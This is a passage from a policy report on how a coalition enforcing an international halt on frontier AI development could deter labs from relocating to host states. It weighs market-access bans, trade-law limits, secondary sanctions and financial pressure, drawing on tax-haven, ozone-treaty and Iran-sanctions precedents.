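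A haven can also lose any one of its thousands of customers without much harm, and it often has wealthy users in large countries who want it to survive. Switzerland had both advantages, but its bank secrecy still gave way when the United States threatened the banks themselves. A relocated AI lab would probably have few such supporters in large countries.

### Risks to the host

The war with Iran has shown how vulnerable data centres in a small state can be. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. The UAE now plans to spread the later parts of the Abu Dhabi campus across several sites, put some facilities underground, and add interceptors against drones and missiles.

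A state that hosted a forbidden lab might face similar attacks from stronger opponents, since the MIRI draft allows members to use force as a last resort. The UAE would have to defend a lab without American help, even though its air defences rely heavily on American equipment and American troops are stationed at its Al Dhafra base. Sabotage would be easier for members, because damage to a few transformers or cooling pumps could interrupt a training run for weeks. Members could also impose sanctions on the host's banks and companies.

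The lab might become a threat to the state that hosts it. Anthropic's expected stock-market value is more than three times the UAE's yearly output. A company of that size could influence a small country's politics even if its models were harmless. If the lab built a superintelligence, the government might no longer be able to give the lab orders.

Governments offer mining and oil companies generous terms to attract investment. Once a mine or well exists, the company can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize it. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A relocated lab would face the same risk once its chips were running, much as Sealand's ruling family was able to take over HavenCo. The lab could then regain bargaining power as its models became more capable.

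The host state and the lab's founders would each want protection before committing. The host might insist on guarding the weights, placing officials in the lab and controlling a switch that cuts its power. The founders might resist, since they would have left their home country to escape government control. Good courts help tax havens attract business, but they would be less useful here because neither side would expect a judge to settle a dispute over superintelligence.

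### What could persuade a state to join

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches for countries that cannot match the United States and China. They can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two leaders, pool their efforts with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. The UAE has aligned with the United States, and its ambassador says "We are not hedging". Members of the agreement would be asking such a state to extend a choice it has already made.

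The AI business the Gulf states are planning could survive a halt. G42 wants to sell AI services abroad, and its announcement, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* (AAP), describes the campus as a place to run models for the wider region. The MIRI draft would let supervised clusters keep running existing models, so a state that joined could keep its chips and customers. Inspectors might adapt G42's monitoring system to check for forbidden training.

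Members could also offer computing power to states that have little of it. Giving a country 20,000 H100-equivalents to use would cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, or $3.5 billion a year for ten countries. The offer might appeal to Estonia or El Salvador, but not to the UAE, which already expects far more. A joint project could offer richer states things they cannot buy, such as a share of its income, posts for their scientists and a vote on how to use its models.

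The UAE has accepted a similar bargain before. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two technologies that can also produce material for bombs. In return it got American nuclear cooperation, and a South Korean company later built four reactors that now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE gave up very little that it already had, and a Gulf state without a frontier lab would be in a similar position under a halt. It would probably find it easier to join the halt before a lab arrived than afterwards.

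Any offer to these states has to be believable. In June 2026 the United States suddenly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful model, and G42's permission to buy chips lasts only months at a time. Governments may therefore doubt a promise of permanent access and want their own lab as insurance. Chips on their soil, long contracts and a vote in the joint project would be harder for a later American president to take away than promised access.

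### Holding out for a better offer

A state that expects to join the agreement eventually may still gain by waiting. If ten countries are willing to take a lab, the lab can play them off against one another and none of them will get much. If nine of them join, the tenth can demand a high price from the lab for taking it in, or from the members for turning it away.

Suppose joining the agreement now is worth $2 billion a year to a state. If it waits, members will either raise their offer to $5 billion a year or lose patience and impose penalties that cost it $10 billion a year. If the chance of penalties is 10%, waiting is worth an average of $3.5 billion a year (90% of 5, minus 10% of 10), so the state should hold out. If the chance is 40%, waiting costs it an average of $1 billion a year. Joining now is the better choice once the chance exceeds 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show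 why a generous offer works badly without a credible penalty, since the state may expect a better offer later.

India's nuclear history is encouraging for a state that hopes to outlast restrictions. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main nuclear exporters restricted sales to it after its first test in 1974. In 2008 they agreed to let it buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons. But India waited 34 years for that offer, and it was a very large country that the United States wanted as a partner against China. Singapore or Switzerland could not count on the same treatment.

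Members can make waiting less attractive by promising early joiners any better terms they later give to others. The UAE's nuclear agreement has such a clause, which lets it ask for new terms if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal from the United States. The UAE had agreed to give up enrichment. Saudi Arabia refused to do so for more than a decade, and any concession to the Saudis could reopen the Emirati agreement. A similar clause in an AI agreement would give members a stronger reason to refuse concessions to latecomers, because early joiners could ask for the same terms. It would do little to sway a government that wanted superintelligence for itself, because that government would value superintelligence more than any offer of chips or money.

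## Closing member markets to offshore developers

Members could also refuse to let a relocated lab sell to their people and companies, a measure known as market-access denial. They would enforce it on their own territory, so they would not need the host state's cooperation. Aviation regulators already use this power. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country supervises air safety badly.

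### What to block and how to check

Members would first have to decide whom to exclude. If they named a single lab, it could transfer its models to a new company. Excluding every AI developer in the host state would prevent this but would also punish companies that had nothing to do with the lab. That could be useful, because if the UAE took in a lab and G42 lost its foreign customers as a result, G42 would have a strong reason to ask the government to send the lab away.

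They would then have to choose what to keep out.

| What members block | Example | How a seller might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A bank in a member state runs a copy of the weights on its own computers | Train the model a little further and rename it |
| The service | An engineer in a member state uses the model over the internet | Sell through a company in a third country |
| Goods made with the model | A member state imports a drug that the model helped to design | Leave the model out of the paperwork |

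Customs officers cannot tell from a model's answers where it was trained, so members could require the seller to prove its origin with records of the training run from a licensed data centre. A lab that had trained its model offshore would have to forge these records, and the forgeries would not match the data centre's own.

*Beyond Training* (2026) examines 20 ways of governing AI models in use and finds that a national regulator could use 16. It could directly order seven of these, including identity checks on customers and limits on the countries where a model may run. But the regulator has no authority outside its territory, and its rules bind foreign providers only if they sell or operate there. In practice, it would have to act against domestic resellers, cloud companies and customers.

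Resellers could hide that they were selling access to a banned model. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, and users of such a product may not know which model it uses. A company in a member state could similarly pass its customers' requests to a banned model. It could also train its own model on the banned model's answers (distillation) and truthfully say that it had trained the model in a member state.

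Published model weights leave another gap. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores after the country's data-protection authority began asking questions, but Italian companies could still run the model themselves because DeepSeek had published its weights.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for closing markets, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries. To be certified, a country would have to adopt international safety standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. Small states could ask the organisation to inspect companies on their behalf.

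The standards could require licences for AI companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, for individual models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's proposed ban on training starts at the same number of operations, but Trager and colleagues would allow larger models under licence. Members of a halt agreement could keep the certification system and make the standards stricter.

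Certified countries would then apply two trade rules:

- **Imports:** they would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. This would include ordinary goods that companies had developed with the help of AI.
- **Exports:** they would not send chips, models or other AI inputs to uncertified countries, and they would agree not to make sales that another member had refused.

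A country might have to write both rules into its own law before it could get a certificate. Governments often leave punishing a treaty-breaker to others, because punishment is expensive and everyone shares the benefit. Under this plan the punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare a host state would have to get the rules changed or risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement would be harder to start and might collapse if one of the largest markets left.

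Certifying countries suits relocation because members would not need to prove anything about a particular lab. But the plan has two gaps. It covers only civilian AI, so a host country could put the lab under its defence ministry and argue that the standards did not apply. The import rule also depends largely on where a model was trained, so a lab might keep selling models it trained before it moved through a cloud company in a member state, unless members added a rule about who owned the models.

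No government has set up such an organisation. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and countries to agree on the structure within six months. The AI summits held since November 2023 have produced declarations instead. Later proposals still offer easier market access as the reward for certification, but they change what is certified. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited bodies certify individual AI systems, which would make it easier to sell those systems abroad. That might help buyers, but a lab could get a harmless product certified while training a dangerous system elsewhere.

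The export rule has come closer to being tried. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats an American export rule, withdrawn in May 2025, as a precedent and a sign that governments are willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. The favoured treatment the United States gave the UAE in July 2026 is similar, except that one government decides who qualifies.

### Import bans and the EU AI Act

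MIRI proposes a simpler rule, a ban on AI services from non-member countries. The ban would protect members' companies from being undercut, and it also has a safety purpose. MIRI points out that a non-member might develop a more capable model than any available inside the coalition, which would make even using it more dangerous. The ban could therefore be worth having even if it persuaded no labs to stay. MIRI does not explain how members would recognise a disguised service.

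The EU AI Act already covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. If a company in Singapore used AI to rank job applicants for a French employer, the Act could apply even though the software never left Singapore. The heaviest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Act lets foreign developers sell in the EU if they follow its rules, whereas an import ban would not.

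Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways companies might obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company could add a person who formally makes each decision, then argue that its software only gives advice and is not an "AI system" as the Act defines it. It could also keep its product at a distance from the EU market, or use the exemptions for scientific research and open-source software. Because the Act was new, Yew and colleagues had seen little such behaviour and relied partly on older cases. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers altered their plants with radiation and chemicals instead.

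Companies would have more reason to try such tricks against an import ban. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the Act raises the cost of developing an affected system by up to 17%, whereas a ban would shut an offshore lab out of the whole market. A consultancy in a member state could have its staff sign reports that a banned model had written, and an inspector would have trouble proving it.

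### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the most successful treaty to restrict trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could keep trading if it showed that it met the treaty's limits.

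Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in 1987. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. South Korea, which exported many goods that used the chemicals, joined in 1992 and is often cited as a country that did so because of the trade rules.

However, countries had other reasons to join besides the trade rules. In 1990 members created a fund to pay for developing countries to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined within two years. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so countries could join without giving up refrigerators. A government that wants superintelligence has no equally good substitute for frontier AI.

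Under the protocol, members also had to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A drug designed with an offshore model would likewise be made with the model but not contain it, and no laboratory test could show that the model was used. The widest version of the import rule proposed by Trager and colleagues is therefore probably unenforceable, at least for goods in which AI played a small part.

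### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus published a model of a "climate club", a group of countries with a common minimum carbon price. Members would charge a flat tariff on everything they imported from non-members. Nordhaus chose a flat tariff for simplicity, since nobody has to work out how much carbon went into each product. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs of up to 10%.

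Without a tariff, no club that made substantial cuts in emissions was stable, because regions did better by leaving. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most of the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not bring in all of them.

Members of an AI agreement could copy the flat tariff to avoid having to trace AI products. Suppose, for illustration, that a host state exported $300 billion of goods a year to members. A 5% tariff would come to $15 billion a year if trade continued unchanged. The host could earn roughly $900 million by renting out 50,000 chips, so it would turn the lab away if it wanted only the rent.

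But Nordhaus's results also suggest that the penalty must grow with what members ask a country to give up. A government that valued superintelligence at trillions of dollars would not give it up to save $15 billion a year. His results also come from a simulation, and no group of countries has tried a tariff of this kind.

### Carbon leakage

Carbon pricing gives some idea of how much activity moves when only some countries restrict it. In 2012 Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared models of what would happen if rich countries cut their emissions alone. In the models, increased emissions elsewhere offset 5 to 19% of the cuts, with an average of 12%. Charging importers for the carbon in their goods reduced the average to 8%.

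Measured leakage has often been lower. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing, although carbon prices were low and factories received many free permits. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without targets because of those targets.

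These figures are a poor guide to how many labs would leave under a halt, since a modest carbon price does not close a factory. They are more useful for judging border measures. Charging importers removed only about a third of the predicted leakage, partly because some leakage does not depend on selling goods back to members. When some countries burn less oil and coal, fuel becomes cheaper and other countries burn more.

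A halt could similarly make frontier researchers and training chips cheaper for a host state, because labs in member states would stop hiring the researchers and buying the chips. Export controls could keep the chips from the host state, but closing member markets would not restrict its access to either.

### How much revenue is at stake

Anthropic made 71% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 in the United States, or $23.5 billion of $33.2 billion (Eastmoney, *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元*, 2026). About a third of its 2025 revenue came from abroad (Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026), so it has become more dependent on its home market.

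Neither report breaks down the foreign revenue by country, so the share from likely members is partly a guess. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. The table applies different guesses to that revenue and assumes that the United States joins the agreement.

| Share of foreign revenue that comes from members | Share of all revenue | Revenue at stake per year |
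|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | $48 billion |
| Half | 85% | $58 billion |
| Three quarters | 93% | $63 billion |
| Nine tenths | 97% | $66 billion |

Three quarters of Anthropic's revenue seems a reasonable middle guess for what a coalition could cut off if it includes the United States, Europe, Japan and other rich American allies. Chinese membership would hardly change that share, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China. American membership matters far more, because a coalition without the United States could cut off at most 29%.

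OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If its customers were spread across countries in the same way, about $37 billion a year would be at stake.

A lab that lost its customers would lose less profit than revenue, because it would also save the cost of serving them, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. If Anthropic eventually kept 30% of its revenue as profit, ten years of profit on the middle figure would be worth about $190 billion, ignoring growth. Replacing the $60 billion of lost sales (M) in the earlier inequality with that amount raises the prize that would justify leaving from $3.5 trillion to $4.8 trillion. That would deter an undecided founder, but not one who expected to own the only superintelligence.

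### Labs that do not need customers

Closing markets has no direct effect on a lab with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence. Under the middle estimate, the chips needed to rebuild a frontier lab would cost about $1.8 billion, less than 0.5 per cent of the assets that the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala manages. A state or a patient investor could buy them without expecting revenue for years.

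Even so, closed markets would make such backers harder to find. Most investors want to sell their shares eventually, and few people would buy into a company that could not sell to the United States or Europe. A lab without customers would also struggle to keep growing, because few funds could pay a computing bill like Anthropic's for long. Difficulty growing would be a smaller handicap if the agreement halted AI development than if the lab had to compete with a joint project.

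Lost sales will not sway a founder who expects superintelligence to bring decisive power. Members would have to keep chips from the founder's lab, or put pressure on the host government, its exporters and others around the founder who still have ordinary interests.

### Services that cross borders

Members would also find it harder to block an AI service than physical goods such as refrigerators. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The restrictions worked because Anthropic was in the United States and obeyed them. An offshore lab could ignore such restrictions and keep accepting customers from member states.

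Even a company that tries to keep people out does not fully succeed. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that outsiders had got around its controls and that its measures for complying with export rules had not always worked. Members would have more trouble stopping customers whom an offshore lab was trying to attract.

The ban could hurt the lab even if some customers evaded it. Only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions. Most of the rest came from usage fees, presumably paid largely by companies. A student might reach a banned model through a foreign connection, but a bank would risk prosecution and would have to explain the payments to its auditors. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, so members could close much of the market by giving orders to a few large companies.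 They could also threaten banks that handled the lab's payments.

### Objections under trade law

The main candidate hosts belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and could complain that a ban broke its rules. Trager and colleagues think restrictions like the ones they propose would probably survive such a complaint. WTO agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security interests. A restriction may have to pass a necessity test, which considers how important its aim is, how much it helps, how far it limits trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Rules based on an agreed international standard would be more likely to survive.

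A dispute over online gambling shows how closing a market to offshore suppliers could break trade rules. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state that hosted gambling sites, challenged American laws that shut those sites out of the US market. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but faulted the United States because it appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take bets on horse races online. The United States did not open its market, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year.

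Members of a halt would have a good answer to a similar complaint, because they would have banned the same training at home. Members of a joint project would find their ban harder to defend, since they would be selling their own frontier models while excluding foreign ones. MIRI's wish to protect coalition companies from cheaper competitors could also weaken the legal case, because WTO rules forbid disguised protection for domestic industry. Members would have a stronger case if they justified the ban only by the danger of the models. Even if they lost, a small host could probably do little to make them comply, judging by the gambling case.

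## Secondary sanctions on those who deal with offshore developers

Secondary sanctions are penalties on third parties, such as suppliers and banks, that deal with a sanctioned target. A lab that has lost its customers still has to buy pumps, cables and spare parts, and it needs a bank to process the payments. Members could use secondary sanctions to make a company in a non-member state choose between doing business with the lab and doing business with members.

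Primary sanctions apply to a country's own people and companies, and to anything that happens on its territory. If the United States put a lab on its sanctions list, American companies could no longer sell to it and American banks would have to freeze its money. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners whom primary sanctions do not cover. The United States cannot easily prosecute a Malaysian firm for a lawful sale in Malaysia, but it can shut that firm out of the American economy. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes such penalties as a very useful threat but risky to carry out, because other governments and companies may push back.

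### Following one payment

Suppose a relocated lab in the UAE owes $10 million to a Malaysian maker of cooling equipment, and neither country has joined the agreement. If the price is in dollars, the payment goes through New York:

1. The lab tells its bank in Abu Dhabi to send the money.
2. The Abu Dhabi bank keeps its dollars in an account at a New York bank, called its correspondent. The correspondent deducts $10 million from that account.
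3. The correspondent passes the money to a second New York bank, where the supplier's Malaysian bank has an account. The two New York banks settle through the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.
4. The second New York bank credits the Malaysian bank, which credits the supplier.

Primary sanctions on the lab are enough to stop this payment, because both New York banks must obey American law.

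The lab could avoid New York banks by paying in Emirati dirhams or Chinese yuan. Secondary sanctions are meant for that case, because the US government can warn that any foreign bank handling a significant payment for the lab may lose its accounts in New York. It already makes this threat to banks that serve Russia's arms industry, and OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, confirms that the threat applies to payments in any currency.

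The Malaysian bank then has to decide whether to handle the payment. If it would earn $20,000 on the payment and makes $50 million a year from business that needs dollars (both figures are invented), it should refuse if the chance of losing its accounts exceeds 1 in 2,500. Members could put the same choice to the Abu Dhabi bank, or threaten the equipment maker with the loss of its customers in member states.

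The most famous penalty on a foreign bank was for violating primary sanctions. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $8.97 billion. It had moved billions of dollars through New York for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and had removed their names from payment messages so that American banks would not notice who they were. Prosecutors had a case because the money passed through New York. If BNP Paribas had handled the same business in euros within Europe, the United States would probably have needed secondary sanctions to punish it.

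### European companies in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows the effect of secondary sanctions fairly clearly. The United States suspended its main secondary sanctions under the deal but, as the Carnegie Endowment explains, kept its primary ones. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, and the secondary sanctions returned in two stages, the second on 5 November, according to Iran Watch's *Why Companies around the World are Reversing Course on Iran Business*. The return of these sanctions was the main legal change for most European companies.

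The European Union wanted the trade to continue and forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions. Many left Iran anyway. RealClearWorld's *Europe’s Leading Companies Are Bowing to U.S. Sanctions* (2018) names Airbus, Maersk, Peugeot, Siemens and Total. *Risky Business*, by UANI, a group that campaigns against trade with Iran, quotes the head of Total as saying that a company could not operate in 130 countries "without access to US financial system". Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, estimated that French companies alone lost €33 billion in deals, investment and revenue.

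Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell 75%, from €20.7 billion in 2017 to €5.1 billion in 2019, according to Euronews (2026). *Sanctions Spur Dramatic Decline of European Imports from Iran* (2019), published by FDD, an American think tank that favours sanctions, cites official figures showing that EU imports from Iran fell 94% in the first half of 2019, when the EU bought no Iranian oil.

Britain, France and Germany tried to keep some trade with Iran going through INSTEX, a company they founded in January 2019. It was meant to match debts so that no money had to move between Europe and Iran. For example, a European importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a European exporter of medicine, while the Iranian buyer of the medicine paid the pistachio grower.

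INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood-treatment medicine in March 2020. The EU and Iran traded that much roughly every 13 minutes in 2017. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking every later proposal. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* mostly blames European governments, which gave INSTEX little money. It also points out that Europe sold far more to Iran than it bought once the oil trade had stopped. This imbalance was a basic problem because INSTEX could match payments only up to the value of the smaller flow.

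The sanctions drove out European companies but did not stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. It also kept selling oil, exporting $46.7 billion of crude in 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that China bought more than 90% of those exports, largely through small refineries and provincial banks that do little business with the United States.

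The Bank of Kunlun lost its access to the American financial system in 2012 for handling Iranian payments, but it stayed in business (Koning, 2024). A bank that the United States has already cut off has little more to lose from American sanctions, so a relocated lab would look for one like it.

### How bank secrecy gave way

Pressure on banks worked better against tax havens. For decades Swiss banks refused to tell foreign tax authorities about their customers. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS, began telling American investigators how the bank helped Americans hide money. A criminal conviction could have ruined UBS, which had a large business in the United States. In February 2009 the bank agreed to pay $780 million and hand over some customers' names. That August the Swiss government agreed to provide details of about 4,450 more accounts.

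Wegelin, then Switzerland's oldest bank, took on customers who were leaving UBS. It had no American branch, but it kept dollars in a correspondent account at UBS in Connecticut. American prosecutors charged Wegelin in 2012 and seized $16 million from that account. The bank pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed.

Congress had meanwhile extended the pressure to foreign banks in general with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which requires them to report their American customers' accounts. If a bank refuses, the United States withholds 30% of certain payments to it from American sources, such as interest and dividends. FATCA works much like a secondary sanction, except that no official has to decide whether to punish an ally's bank. More than 100 governments agreed to help carry it out.

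Other countries then wanted the same information. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, approved a common standard under which governments automatically send one another details of foreigners' accounts. The United States did not join, but exchanges began in 2017 and by 2022 covered 123 million accounts holding about €12 trillion.

### Where the hidden money went

Offshore wealth has not shrunk much relative to the world economy, but more of its owners now pay tax on it. The EU Tax Observatory estimates that about a quarter of it still escapes tax, whereas most of it did before 2013.

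Earlier, less complete measures mainly moved money between havens. In 2009 the large economies pressed havens to sign treaties that required them to provide information on request. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that a treaty reduced the deposits that the partner country's residents held in the haven by about 11%. Tax evaders seem to have moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their country rather than bringing it home.

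Automatic exchange left fewer such places. Elisa Casi and colleagues estimated that it reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by 11.5%, and OECD economists put the fall at about 22%. Casi's team also found signs that some money had moved to the United States. Other owners bought property, since the standard covers bank accounts but not houses. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimated that this accounted for about a quarter of the money that left havens because of the exchange.

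Results like these can be useful to a tax authority because every account it discovers brings in revenue. Members of an AI agreement would gain much less from closing off nine of ten possible hosts if the lab could move to the tenth.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries set up in 1989, writes international rules against money laundering. It publishes a grey list of countries with weak controls and a black list of the worst cases, recently Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks check a listed country's payments more closely and sometimes stop dealing with it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the grey list reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

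The UAE was put on the grey list in March 2022. Foreign direct investment in the country still reached a record that year, so the listing probably cost it much less than the average. The UAE tightened its controls anyway, perhaps because it wants to be a respectable financial centre, and came off the list in February 2024.

Since 2012, the rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) have required countries to block funding for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in line with UN sanctions. Members of an AI agreement could ask the FATF to extend these rules to banned AI projects. But the FATF decides by consensus, and its members include India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland, so a country that might host relocated developers could hold up the change.

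### Whom members could reach

How well secondary sanctions worked against a lab would depend on how much its partners earned in member states. The table gives rough judgements for a coalition that includes the United States and Europe.

| Who deals with the lab | What members could take away | Could members reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Large equipment makers | Customers and parts in member states | Yes |
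| International cloud companies | Customers and chip supplies | Yes |
| Large banks | Dollar and euro accounts | Yes |
| Private investors | Access to members' stock markets and banks | Mostly |
| The host's state fund | Its investments in member states | Yes, at a high diplomatic cost |
| Small banks with only local business | Very little | Rarely |
| The host's electricity company | Very little | Only by punishing the whole country |
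| Smugglers and cryptocurrency dealers | Very little, since they can reopen under new names | Rarely |

Secondary sanctions would have to make suppliers refuse to sell to the lab, because a wealthy backer could afford higher payment fees. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, fees on payments between Russia and China rose to as much as 12% after the United States expanded its secondary sanctions, and a new network of banks later cut them to between 0.5% and 1%. Even a 12% fee on the $1.8 billion chip bill in the middle rebuilding estimate would add only $216 million.

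Secondary sanctions might do more by frightening the host country. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) examines banks sanctioned between 2021 and 2025. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the share with a dollar correspondent bank fell from 87% to 28%, and the share with a euro correspondent from 85% to 22%. In the four countries where sanctions expanded most, banks that were not sanctioned also lost connections, probably because foreign banks no longer thought those countries worth the risk.

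A similar retreat from Singapore or Switzerland would threaten one of the country's main industries. The government might expel the lab to prevent that, even if the lab could manage without foreign banks.

Members might hesitate to impose secondary sanctions. In Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*, the former Treasury official Edward Fishman says that many companies have ignored American threats to impose them. He asks, "do you really want to strain your relationship with the UAE or China?" Members that had just sold the UAE hundreds of thousands of chips would face the same question.

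### The penalties in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would let members put pressure on a host in stages. Article XII covers anyone who is trying to build superintelligence, including states that never joined or have left. Members should normally try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they resort to sabotage, seizure or military strikes, although they may skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

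The draft does not specify whether the sanctions would be secondary or who would impose them. It permits but does not require members to act, so each could leave the expensive work to others. The council may "call for sanctions" on a coalition member that breaks the rules, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could hardly do so against either of them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also note that the UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran when Iran accepted limits in 2015. A host would have more reason to give up a lab if members promised in advance to end the sanctions once inspectors confirmed that the work had stopped. The draft contains such a promise for the use of force but not for sanctions.

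### A coalition of middle powers

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed an agreement that could begin without the United States or China. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would add targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. As a last resort, they could claim a right of self-defence.

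All members would impose each penalty together, so the target could not single out one member for retaliation. Conjecture and ControlAI expect the pressure to increase as countries join. Eventually either superpower could seriously damage the other by joining, and the last superpower outside would be isolated.

The population requirement is hard to meet. The EU, Britain and Japan produce about a quarter of the world's output but have about 8% of its people. The EU and India together would meet both the output and population requirements. Without India or China, the coalition would need many large developing countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, which have no frontier labs and many other issues on which to use their influence.

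Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that the plan is unrealistic because it is honest about what stopping a superpower would take. He sees no way that an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Middle powers have little money or influence to spare for a global mission. The plan also offers them no easy way out, while any member that defected could expect a large reward. Washington could, for example, offer good trade terms to the first country to leave. Supporters of the plan have suggested heavy penalties for defectors, but they accept that the plan would work only if governments were truly convinced of the danger.

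Leicht is probably right about pressure on the United States. European governments could not even protect their own companies' trade with Iran from American sanctions, so it is hard to believe they could impose an embargo on America. He concedes that countries important to the chip supply chain have leverage, but he thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

His criticism applies much less to a small host country. If the United States and China had both joined, the coalition would be pressuring a country like the UAE, which trades heavily with members and could not retaliate on the same scale. If the United States stayed out, a European lab could move there, and the coalition could do little about it.

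### The need for a dominant financial centre

The threat to close a bank's accounts works only if members control accounts that the bank needs. Among banks in poorer and middle-income countries that list their correspondents, 90% have one for dollars, 88% for euros and only 34% for yuan, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. A coalition that included Europe but not the United States would therefore have some financial power over a small host, though the host's banks could still use dollars.

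American sanctions on Iran, Russia and North Korea have had disappointing results partly because China has provided the main way around them. If China joined sanctions against an offshore lab and closed its provincial banks to it, the lab would find it much harder to replace the dollar.

Frequent sanctions also encourage people to build alternatives. Between 2014 and 2021, the dollar's share of foreign banks' lending to Russia fell from about 65% to 25%, while the euro's rose from about 20% to 45%. The economist Marco Garofalo concludes that using a dominant currency to coerce others weakens the power it gives. But Matvos and Neiman found little movement away from the dollar outside the heavily sanctioned countries. Sanctions on one small host country would probably not change that, though a lab there could use any payment networks that Russia and China had already built.

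### Speed

Large companies can react to secondary sanctions almost at once. When the United States sanctioned the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, China's biggest state oil companies immediately suspended purchases of seaborne Russian oil.

The effect can also fade quickly. After the United States sanctioned two other Russian oil companies in January 2025, Chinese imports of Russian oil fell by about 9% compared with a year earlier, then rose by nearly 10% from the first quarter to the second. China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan from Russian companies in April 2024, but by May a growing number of those companies were making arrangements with smaller banks, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*.

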